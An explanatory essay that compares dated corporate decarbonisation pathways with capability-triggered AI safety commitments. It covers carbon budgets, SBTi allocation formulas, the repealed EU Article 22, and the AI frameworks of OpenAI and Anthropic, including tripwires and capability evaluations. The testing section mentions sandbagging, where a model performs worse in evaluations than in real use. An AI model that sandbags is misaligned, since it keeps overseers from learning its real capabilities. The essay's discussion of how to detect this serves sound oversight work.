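# Dated decarbonisation targets and capability-triggered AI commitments: which kind of plan suits which risk

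## What are the two kinds of plan, and why compare them?

Companies that create or face a large risk often publish a plan for controlling it. In climate policy, the usual plan is a dated pathway, in which a company sets target levels for a quantity, nearly always its yearly greenhouse gas emissions, on a series of future dates. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly made capability-triggered commitments instead, also known as if-then commitments. They promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, whatever the year. That capability is called the trigger. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or tight security around the files that make up the model.

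Google, which is also a frontier AI developer, has a dated plan. It aims to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, ESG Dive reports. In 2025 they were 81 percent above the 2019 level, so Google would have to cut them by about 72 percent to meet the target. The goal is voluntary. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* quotes a description of it as "intentionally aspirational" and notes that it covers only some of the emissions in Google's supply chain.

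For the conditional kind, take OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could have got from the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises strong security for such a model, and promises not to release it until safeguards against misuse have sufficiently reduced the risk. There is no deadline anywhere in this. At the next level up, "Critical", which includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the promise is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. (In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical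 capabilities* (2026) the company announced that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.)

### Four choices

Anyone drafting either kind of plan has to decide what to measure, what sets the deadline, what the company must then do, and who judges whether it has done it.

Google measures its greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes. Supply-chain emissions are harder to count and depend on assumptions, but the result is still one number a year that anyone can compare with the 2019 figure. OpenAI has no comparable unit. Its staff run capability evaluations, which are tests meant to show what a model can do, and someone then has to judge whether the results amount to "meaningful" help for a novice.

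A plan's deadline can be set by a date or by an event. Google's 2030 deadline is known in advance and will arrive whether or not the company is ready. A dangerous AI capability might arrive with the next model, or not for years. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before. Faster releases benefit customers but make long notice of a dangerous capability less likely.

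Google has promised an outcome and can choose how to achieve it, while OpenAI has promised to put safeguards in place and not to release a model until they are good enough. OpenAI's promise therefore penalises lateness by delaying the release. If Google misses its 2030 goal, the goal itself imposes no further consequence.

A penalty that a company imposes on itself is only as reliable as the people who decide whether it applies. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. So the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it may. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved slightly away from this. According to Anthropic (2026), a trust that helps oversee the company has been able since April 2026 to request outside review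 of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

An outside reviewer checks Google's emissions figures, but the check is narrow. In a letter dated June 2026 and published by Google's parent company (Alphabet, 2026), the reviewer said it knew of no material changes needed to selected environmental figures for 2025. It drew no conclusion about the rest of the environmental report. A check like this can establish that the emissions figures are right, but not whether the target is a good one or whether Google will hit it.

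### Dates for the hazard and dates for the safeguards

Dates usually apply to different things in climate policy and in AI commitments, so their success or failure in climate policy doesn't show whether they will work for AI.

Climate plans set dates for reducing the hazard itself. A company that has halved its emissions adds half as much to the problem each year, so meeting the target reduces the danger. With AI, the hazard lies in what a model can do, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to make its models less capable by any particular year. Most of the dates AI developers have set so far are for expanding safeguards.

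Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend), safeguards against misuse and public policy. One aim is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. Another is to run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching those research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. The company describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress in public.

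A developer that hits every date on such a list may still end up in a more dangerous position than when it started, because its models may have improved faster than its safeguards. The harm from missing a date is also harder to measure than it is for an emissions target, where a company that falls short has emitted a known number of extra tonnes. If a developer finishes a safeguard six months late, the delay may have done no harm or a great deal, depending on what its models learned to do in that time.

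AI plans could also limit the hazard itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders want AI laboratories to agree on those limits, with safeguards required before each step up. This is much closer to an emissions cap than a safeguards roadmap is, but it is only a proposal, and its requirements would be triggered by steps in capability rather than by dates.

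### A legal duty, adopted and then deleted

Google's goal and OpenAI's framework both began as voluntary promises. The comparison has a legal side because the European Union came close to making plans of the climate kind compulsory. A plan duty is a legal obligation on a company to adopt, and perhaps carry out, a plan for a stated risk, and the EU wrote one into its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, the CSDDD. (A directive is an EU law that member states must turn into national law.)

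Article 22 of that directive, as published before the repeal (European Union, 2025), required large companies to "adopt and put into effect" a climate transition plan with dated targets. For most companies, "large" meant having more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Each company's plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make its business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, and the company had to update the plan every year with an account of its progress.

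"Adopt and put into effect" contains two obligations. A company can satisfy the first with a document, while the second concerns its conduct, where the duty was weaker. "Best efforts" suggests that a company that tried properly and fell short would not automatically have broken the law. The directive also required national authorities to supervise the "adoption and design" of the plan, but not its execution. Still, member states had to set the maximum fine for breaches of the directive at no less than 5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

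No company ever had to comply with Article 22, because the EU removed it well before July 2028, the earliest date of application given in EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1760* (2024). The European Commission and the Council had at first wanted only to simplify the requirements, according to the law firm Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*, but the final text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), deleted the whole article. The EU published that text on 26 February 2026, and it took effect on 18 March, the date of the consolidated version, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026).

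The legislators repealed the plan provisions because they found them disproportionate, mainly due to the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and thought they could create legal uncertainty. They did not argue that dated targets are the wrong tool for climate risk, so the repeal is evidence about how burdensome and clear a plan requirement is, but little evidence about dated targets themselves.

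The objection about uncertainty might apply more strongly to a plan duty for AI, since "meaningful help to a novice" is vaguer than a tonne of carbon dioxide. The objection about burden looks weaker, because there are so few companies to supervise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies besides Anthropic that have adopted safety frameworks of this general kind.

A duty to report on climate plans survives in a separate law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which the 2026 amendments narrowed to companies with a turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees. The reporting standard in Better Regulation's *Disclosure Requirement E1-1* (2024) requires a company to disclose its transition plan for climate change mitigation. The 2026 directive called for a substantial revision of the standards within six months, so the details may differ from the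 2024 wording. The reporting duty does not oblige a company to carry out its plan.

AI law, meanwhile, has been moving towards plans. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks have become a foundation for regulation, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The deleted Article 22 binds nobody, but it is a useful model for anyone who wants to draft a stronger duty for AI. Its text, which legislators once agreed on, would have made companies both write a plan and act on it.

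### Sudden harm, and two things a planner may not know

Climate damage builds up with emissions, so cutting them earlier under a dated target prevents a proportionate amount of harm. The AI risks that capability-triggered commitments address may cause no harm until capabilities pass some threshold, and then cause severe harm suddenly.

With a discontinuous risk, harm hardly changes as some underlying quantity grows, then jumps when the quantity passes a certain point. The risk from emissions is mostly gradual, since each extra tonne does a little more damage, though the climate has thresholds too, such as the possible collapse of an ice sheet. The risk from AI may be more discontinuous. A model that supplies nine tenths of what an attacker needs for a weapon might lead to no attacks, and its slightly better successor might supply the rest.

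OpenAI applies a related criterion to the capabilities it tracks most closely. The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure could put it right. This criterion concerns what happens once the harm begins, whereas discontinuity concerns how it begins. Waiting for the first damage before responding is a bad way to manage a risk with both features.

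The walker on the lake may not know when they will reach the thin ice, which depends on how fast they are going, or where the thin ice is, which depends on the lake. A better estimate of their speed won't help them find the thin ice.

A trigger works fairly well when the timing of a risk is unknown. OpenAI does not need to forecast when a model will be able to help a novice make a weapon, because its promise applies whenever that happens. But somebody still has to decide which level of capability is dangerous, and developers have not all chosen the same one. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's "High" level covers deploying a weapon as well as making one, requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage, and has no 2021 baseline. Anthropic also changed its view of where its threshold for help with novel weapons belonged, and in May 2026 rewrote it "to better track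 the threat model of concern".

Google's position is almost the reverse. It knows its deadline, 2030, and its target, half of its 2019 emissions, but not whether halving them is enough. Governments have dealt with the uncertainty about where the danger begins, for planning purposes, by agreeing on limits to warming and working backwards from them.

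## Why can emissions cuts be planned by date?

Governments can work backwards from a temperature limit because carbon dioxide accumulates. The warming it causes depends mostly on how much people have emitted in total, and little on when they emitted it. Warming rises almost in a straight line with total emissions, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) uses a slope of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions. The amount the world can still emit within that limit is the remaining carbon budget.

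The carbon budget for 1.5 °C can be calculated in a few steps. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, compared with 1850–1900, which leaves 0.26 °C. Forster and colleagues set aside 0.10 °C of that for future warming from everything other than carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide, the other 0.16 °C allows about 360 Gt, counted from the middle of that decade. They then subtract the 213 Gt emitted from then to the end of 2025, and another 7 Gt for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. This leaves 130 Gt from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. (The rounded numbers give 140, presumably because the published figure comes from unrounded ones.) The world emits about 42 Gt a year, so at that rate the budget will last a little over three years.

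That figure is less certain than it looks, because the "even chance" reflects only uncertainty about the slope. If other emissions fall faster or slower than the calculation assumes, the budget could be some 200 Gt larger or smaller, which is more than the total now remaining. The estimate has also changed since the last major assessment by the UN's climate science panel, whose equivalent budget, counted from 2020, was 370 Gt larger. The world emitted about 250 Gt of the difference over six years. Changes in the science removed the rest, which is nearly as much as the total now remaining, mostly because newer models give more weight to the cooling effect of air pollution, which will fade as people burn less fuel.

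A planner can live with this. These revisions change how fast emissions should fall, but not whether they should.

### From a global budget to one company's path

The physics gives a total for the world but no way to divide it. Many companies take their rules for dividing it from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity whose subsidiary checks companies' targets against its standards. More than 11,000 companies have set targets this way, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. SBTi released version 2.0 on 11 June 2026 (SBTi, 2026). It takes effect in February 2027, but companies can still set targets under version 1 until the end of that year.

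A company starts with a base year, against which it measures its cuts. Version 2.0 requires the most recent year with comprehensive data, and a new base year each time the company renews its targets. The company then sets a boundary, which normally includes the whole corporate group, and sorts the emissions within it into three scopes. Scope 1 is emissions from the company's own chimneys and vehicles. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. Targets must cover all of scopes 1 and 2. Large companies, and medium-sized ones in high-income countries, must also set scope 3 targets.

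A company must cut its emissions to a "residual" level, meaning whatever is left after every feasible cut, by 2050 at the latest. To call its target "net zero", it must also neutralise those remaining emissions. Interim targets, each covering five years, fill the period between the base year and 2050.

What remains is the allocation rule, which decides how much each company may emit along the way. A companion document on methods, which SBTi (2026) opened for public comment in June, sets out several. The simplest is a straight line, under the name "linear contraction":

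target-year emissions = B − (B − R) × (t − b) ÷ (n − b)

If a company cuts its emissions by the same amount each year, its target for any year can be calculated from its emissions in the base year, its net-zero year and the residual level it plans to reach by then. A firm that emits 1 megatonne (Mt, a million tonnes) in 2025 and aims for zero in 2050 has to cut 0.04 Mt a year, so its target for 2030 is 0.8 Mt.

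A straight line suits an office-based business better than a cement works, which can't easily stop emitting and whose output may grow. For heavy industry there is a sector-intensity method, the Sectoral Decarbonization Approach. It sets a target for emissions per tonne of product, and it moves every company in a sector towards the same figure by the net-zero year:

target intensity = d × p × m + S

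S is the sector's intensity in the net-zero year, and d is the gap between the company's intensity today and S. The factor p is the share of the sector's own cut in intensity still to be made, and it falls from 1 to 0. The factor m adjusts for changes in market share. It is the company's share of the sector's output in the base year divided by its projected share in the target year, capped at 1.

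Take the cement maker in the draft's own example. It emits 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, and the sector has to reach 0.033 by 2050, so d is 0.667. In 2030 p is 0.813, and the company's market share stays put, so m is 1. That gives a target of 0.575, a cut of about 18 percent. (The draft prints 0.613 and 12.5 percent, which doesn't follow from its own inputs. Either the value of p or the answer must be a slip.)

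The market-share factor is meant to limit the sector's total emissions. If the cement maker planned to double its market share, m would be 0.5 and its target would drop to 0.304. Without such an adjustment, a growing company could meet its intensity target while the sector overshot its total, unless shrinking rivals cut back enough to compensate. Because m is capped at 1, a company that loses market share doesn't get an easier target.

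A steelworks cuts its emissions mostly by closing furnaces, which neither formula describes. SBTi therefore offers a third route, an asset decarbonisation plan, in which the company schedules the replacement or retirement of each big piece of equipment. One of the draft's examples is a steelmaker emitting 8.2 Mt a year whose furnaces are due to close in 2033, 2038 and 2040. Its target for 2030 is a cut of 1.7 percent. An outsider who looked only at that target, and not at the closure dates, would think the company was doing nothing.

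### What a delay costs

Because what matters is total emissions, the effect of starting late is easy to calculate. If the firm that emits 1 Mt in 2025 cuts its emissions in a straight line to zero in 2050, it emits 12.5 Mt in total, which is the area of a triangle 25 years long and 1 Mt a year high. If it stays at 1 Mt a year for five years and then cuts in a straight line to zero in 2050, it emits 5 Mt before the cuts begin and 10 Mt during them, for a total of 15 Mt.

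To keep to 12.5 Mt after the delay, the firm can emit only 7.5 Mt from 2030 onwards. If its emissions fall steadily from 1 Mt a year to zero, they average 0.5 Mt a year, so the 7.5 Mt lasts 15 years and the firm must reach zero in 2045. In general, each year of waiting brings the finishing date forward by a year.

| Cuts begin | Emissions reach zero | Cut each year | Total from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
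| 2025 | 2050 | 0.04 Mt | 12.5 Mt |
| 2030 | 2050 | 0.05 Mt | 15 Mt |
| 2030 | 2045 | 0.067 Mt | 12.5 Mt |
| 2035 | 2040 | 0.2 Mt | 12.5 Mt |

So a firm can make up for a missed tonne by cutting faster later, but the required cuts grow quickly with delay. A five-year delay raises the yearly cut by two thirds, and a ten-year delay makes it five times as large. If the firm still hasn't started cutting by the middle of 2037, it will have used up all 12.5 Mt and would have to stop emitting immediately.

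The current rules don't make companies make up for missed cuts. SBTi's linear method starts from the latest base year "regardless of past cumulative emissions". A firm that made no cuts for five years would take 2030 as its new base year, draw a new line to 2050 and emit 15 Mt in total. The standard correctly says that higher emissions in the target year lead to steeper cuts in the next cycle, since the firm must now cut 0.05 Mt a year instead of 0.04, but the steeper cuts don't remove the extra 2.5 Mt from the air.

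Each cycle also allows a smaller amount of excess emissions, because only emissions in the target year count towards success. A firm could emit 1 Mt a year through 2029, drop to 0.8 Mt in 2030 and meet its target, having emitted 0.4 Mt more than the line allowed.

One option in the draft comes closer to the physics by letting a company with an asset plan work to a carbon budget, so the company can choose when it emits but not how much in total. For a company with 250 tonnes of miscellaneous emissions in 2025, the draft gives a budget of 3,125 tonnes to 2050, which is the same triangle on a much smaller scale. But this budget also runs from the base year, so it holds a late company to its original total only if the company carries the old budget forward when it renews its targets.

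### The dates in Article 22

The EU's plan duty, since deleted, had a similar timetable. Article 22 of the due diligence directive required a company's plan to contain targets for 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. Companies also had to update their plans every year. The targets had to be "based on conclusive scientific evidence", in the words of the summary in *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Climate Change Laws of the World).

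The 2050 target sets the company's final goal. A five-year target allows about enough time to plan and build something, and it falls due soon enough that some of the managers who set it may still be there. The yearly update shows whether the company has fallen behind while it still has time to correct. With only the 2050 target, a company could emit at its present rate until 2049 without breaking a promise, but by then it would have emitted nearly twice as much as a company that had cut its emissions in a straight line towards the target.

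NOVA BHRE's *The EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* lists what the plan needed besides dates: the means of cutting emissions that the company had identified, the main actions it would take, how it would pay for them, and what its management and supervisory bodies would do. A regulator with these details can tell whether a 2035 target is backed by a funded project.

Article 22 was weak on the size of the targets. It called for targets for absolute emissions, as opposed to emissions per unit of output, only "where appropriate". A company that cuts its emissions per tonne of product by 18 percent but sells 22 percent more product emits as much as before, so it uses up a carbon budget just as fast. The article also had no formula like the ones above, so each company would have had to work out what 1.5 °C and "conclusive scientific evidence" implied for its own emissions. The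 European Commission was due to write guidance on the plans, which might have filled the gap, but Preferred by Nature's *Breakdown* (2025) records that the political deal of December 2025 dropped that guidance too.

A regulator who wanted to revive the duty could use the timetable from Article 22 and the calculations from SBTi. The two fit together fairly well because both run in five-year steps to 2050. They are also about equally lenient, since the SBTi standard, like Article 22, requires only "best efforts".

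### What has to be true for dates to work

Planning emissions cuts by date depends on four conditions: people can measure emissions, everyone knows they should fall, there is an agreed end point, and a company that falls behind can catch up. If any of these were missing, a dated pathway would be hard to write or hard to trust. Climate policy meets these conditions only partly.

The largest source of emissions is measured well, but several others are measured poorly. Forster and colleagues give an uncertainty of 8 percent either way for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, 30 percent for methane and 70 percent for carbon dioxide from land-use change. National governments' figures for all greenhouse gases in 2023 add up to 10.6 Gt less than the scientists' estimate, mostly because the two define emissions differently. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes forests grow faster, and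 governments count that growth on land they manage as a reduction in their emissions, while the scientists treat it as natural. Either convention would work for planning, provided the people who set the budget and the people who report against it use the same one.

Supply chains are a harder case. A carmaker's scope 3 emissions include those from the steelworks that supply it, the trucks that deliver the steel and the cars it sells, and it owns none of these. The same tonne is also counted in several companies' accounts, since the steelmaker's scope 1 emissions are part of the carmaker's scope 3. This double counting is harmless if the aim is to get both companies to act, but it means nobody can add up corporate targets and compare the total with 130 Gt.

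SBTi's draft gives companies flexibility over scope 3 emissions. A company may leave out any scope 3 category that makes up less than 5 percent of the total, and all of its employees' commuting. If it can show that none of the usual methods reasonably fits the emissions from customers using its products, it may cut an equal quantity in another category, or apply for an exception under which it sets a target for 2050 and a plan with interim milestones. It can also avoid counting tonnes by setting a target for the share of its suppliers that have their own climate targets or already meet the net-zero benchmark. In one of the draft's examples, a company with 15 percent of its suppliers meeting either condition has to raise that share to 70 percent by 2030.

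NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) objects that so much choice might make targets hard to compare, and that outsiders might be unable to tell an ambitious target from one that only just passes. That seems right, but the stricter alternative also has a problem. SBTi's chair points out that scope 3 emissions depend on the decisions of thousands of suppliers and customers, and a company can't do much to keep a promise about what others will decide. Dated targets work best for emissions from what a company owns, and become more like forecasts the further they reach into the supply chain.

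The direction is the least controversial part, because a tonne less carbon dioxide means slightly less warming whatever the level of emissions. A company can therefore start cutting before anyone has settled how far it must go. However, cutting the sulphur pollution from burning coal removes some cooling, and Forster and colleagues name the decline in that cooling as one reason why warming has been so fast, alongside record greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting its own emissions may also be the wrong direction for a particular company, even when global emissions need to fall. For example, a maker of heat pumps that doubles its sales may well emit more itself while its customers emit less. A growing company can also buy a rising share of low-carbon electricity while its total emissions from electricity rise. For that reason, under the new standard, large companies that expect their electricity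 use to grow by more than 20 percent a year can't rely on a target for the share alone and must also set one for emissions. Operators of fast-growing data centres may be among them.

There is real agreement that emissions cuts should end at net zero, because warming from carbon dioxide continues for roughly as long as people add more of it than they remove. The year for reaching net zero is a political choice, which the EU has written into law. The European Commission's *European Climate Law* page describes a binding target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, with intermediate targets for 2030 and 2040. The law applies to the EU and its member states, and it remained in force after the duty on companies ended.

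But the agreed date and the budget no longer match. If the whole world's carbon dioxide emissions fell in a straight line from 42 Gt a year now to zero in 2050, the total would be about 500 Gt, nearly four times the budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C. By the same calculation as before, 500 Gt leads to warming of about 1.7 °C. To stay within 130 Gt on a straight line, the world would have to reach zero in early 2032. SBTi describes its aim as helping to limit warming to 1.5 °C "by the end of the century", which allows warming to exceed the limit and then come back down. A company that follows the linear method perfectly is doing its share of a plan that reaches zero in 2050, but it is debatable whether that plan should still be labelled "1.5 °C". Dated pathways in general carry this risk, because people can keep agreeing on a date for years after the reasoning behind it no longer holds.

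Measurement also can't settle how the carbon budget should be shared. The linear method gives each company a share in proportion to what it emits today. If two firms make the same quantity of the same product, but one emits 1 Mt a year and the other, with older equipment, emits 2 Mt, straight-line cuts to 2050 allow the first 12.5 Mt and the second 25 Mt. The firm that invested early gets the smaller allowance. The sector-intensity method narrows this gap by making both firms converge on the same emissions intensity, but the dirtier firm still emits more every year until they meet. Dividing the budget mainly by past emissions or ability to pay would give different shares again. The new standard is easier on small companies everywhere and on medium-sized ones in poorer countries, mainly because it excuses them from scope 3 targets and some paperwork, but it doesn't give them a larger share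 of the budget.

These disputes are serious, but they haven't stopped anyone from writing a dated pathway. A company that thinks its share is unfair still knows its target, and so does everyone else. Whether companies meet their targets is a separate matter.

The possibility of catching up may be the most important of the four, because it makes a missed date tolerable. Catching up keeps total emissions the same, but the world is slightly warmer in the meantime, which could matter a good deal if the climate is near a tipping point. Once the carbon budget is gone, cutting faster is no longer enough to catch up, and someone has to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Forster and colleagues think that for a small overshoot a tonne removed probably cancels a tonne emitted, but they cite model studies in which this holds less well when the overshoot is large. With about three years of budget left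 at current rates, a company that misses its 2030 target will probably have to rely on removal to catch up.

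## How does a capability-triggered commitment work?

AI developers have no equivalent of a carbon budget. When they began to write plans for catastrophic risk in 2023, people in the field disagreed about whether dangerous models were imminent or very far off, so there was no obvious date to plan for. That year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that developers tie their safeguards to what models can do. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI followed in December, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* still credits METR's proposal.

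Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, described its general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In this form, the developer also promises to delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. By the time the paper came out, Google DeepMind had a framework too, and sixteen companies had said they would have similar ones ready for an AI summit in France in 2025.

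### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on when

Karnofsky mainly argues that people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree to such a promise. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the promise to produce real safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect the promise to require little more than running tests.

A capability-triggered commitment can appeal to people who disagree about how likely the capability is. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of expected harm if models gain a certain capability, and none if they don't. A person who puts the chance at 50 percent expects $5 billion of benefit from building the safeguard now, and is in favour. A person who puts it at 5 percent expects $0.5 billion, and is against. If the developer builds the safeguard only when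 the capability appears, the first person expects a net gain of 0.5 × (10 − 1), or $4.5 billion, and the second expects 0.05 × (10 − 1), or $0.45 billion. Both should accept the commitment if the tests for the capability cost less than $0.45 billion.

More generally, if p is the chance of the capability appearing, B the harm prevented and C the cost of the safeguard, building now is worthwhile when pB > C. The conditional promise is worthwhile when p(B − C) exceeds the cost of testing. If tests cost little, the decision depends mostly on whether B exceeds C, and people with very different estimates of p can agree about that.

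They may not agree. Karnofsky accepts that some people think nobody can usefully weigh a new technology's costs and benefits in advance, and that others think the danger is so large and so near that no testing regime would be cautious enough. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests will detect the capability when it appears, and that the developer can have the safeguard ready in time. Neither assumption is safe, so a real commitment has more parts than an "if" and a "then".

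### The parts of a commitment

The Carnegie Endowment paper uses chemical and biological weapons as its worked example. It starts from a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to harm. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video. If an AI model could do the same, anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser. The risk also depends on conditions outside the model. For example, tight enough controls on DNA synthesis might stop the novice however good the advice was.

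The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the subject, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. These figures make the tripwire much easier to test for than OpenAI's "meaningful" help.

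Only some dangerous capabilities make good triggers. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon, and the safeguards should be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. Fraud probably fails the damage test, because a model that is very good at it would cause some early losses, and banks would then improve their defences before the total became catastrophic.

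The developer then needs a test. Ideally, the developer would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and see whether they did better than a control group without the model. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so developers use easier substitutes.

One advantage of an easier test is that a model will usually pass it before becoming dangerous. The danger line is the capability level at which serious harm becomes possible without further safeguards. A warning line is a trigger that a developer deliberately sets below the danger line. The gap between the two should cover the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in place.

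Choosing the size of that gap is difficult. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and the threshold. If a developer retests whenever its models have grown fourfold, that buffer should prevent any model from crossing the whole gap between two tests. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates because evaluation science was not mature enough to determine the right buffer size confidently. Developers therefore still need to do some forecasting. A developer that needs nine months to build a safeguard has to set its warning line nine months ahead of the danger, which requires estimating how fast its models are improving.

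Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The second safeguard protects the first, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The second safeguard also rules out publishing the weights of a model that has reached the trigger, at least with the technology of 2024.

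A stop clause covers the case in which the safeguards aren't ready. Under Karnofsky's strict version, the developer should not release the model or even store it. A ban on release alone wouldn't reduce the risk of theft, because thieves can steal a model before its release. In practice the developer would probably have to pause training when it saw warning signs, since it could hardly train a model that it wasn't allowed to store.

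Someone has to decide whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky expected companies to decide this themselves at first, and outside auditors, then regulators, to take a larger role later. He thought rules based on proven commitments might be possible within about two years. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

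### How developers test for a capability

A test can easily underestimate a model's abilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on a biology test by refusing questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using its most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If OpenAI planned to release the weights, it would also consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques.

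This work, known as elicitation, takes skill and time, and developers don't always do it well. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering, or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability. A newer difficulty is that a model may perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI tries to find a method that overcomes this and, if it can't, assumes a cautiously high score.

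A test can also overstate a model's ability. The model may have memorised a similar problem from its training data, and fail when the details change. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions and answers off the public web.

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble the real task. In the most realistic feasible test that the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, novices carry out laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, which is slow and expensive. In another, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a messaging app. This doesn't measure any particular model, but it shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for quicker tests. Plain questions about biology and chemistry are at the cheap end, and were the most common kind of test in 2024.

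OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and chooses in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the internal safety group can ask for a more expensive "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies or experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. The group decides whether the model has reached the threshold based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than on the score alone.

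Judgement matters because a quick test is much better at ruling a capability out than at establishing it. Anyone who can coach a novice through making a biological weapon can answer basic questions about biology, so a model that fails those questions almost certainly can't coach the novice. But a pass doesn't show that the model can, since plenty of people who could answer the questions couldn't do the coaching.

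Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass a simple test 99 percent of the time, and one without it would pass 60 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.3 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15 percent. As models improve and all start to pass, the developer loses its best source of reassurance without gaining much evidence of danger. It is then in a grey zone, where it cannot show whether the risk is low or high.

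Karnofsky suggests preparing for this with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through all of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show that, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as though the model may well have the capability.

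When it is unclear whether a model has the capability, the developer's obligations depend on how it worded the trigger. If safeguards are due when a model "has" the capability, a developer that puts the chance at 15 percent can carry on without them. If they are due when the developer "cannot rule out" the capability, the same estimate requires them. The second wording is safer, but it will sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model, and this will happen more often as the easy tests become useless.

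According to its governance framework, OpenAI has taken the cautious reading, treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced stricter controls for a model called Astra on that basis. OpenAI's main framework is less definite because it leaves the safety group to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

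### Why not limit the risk directly?

People ultimately care about harm, and capability is only one of its causes. Instead of a capability threshold, a developer could set a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. For instance, it might promise that no model will raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one in ten thousand.

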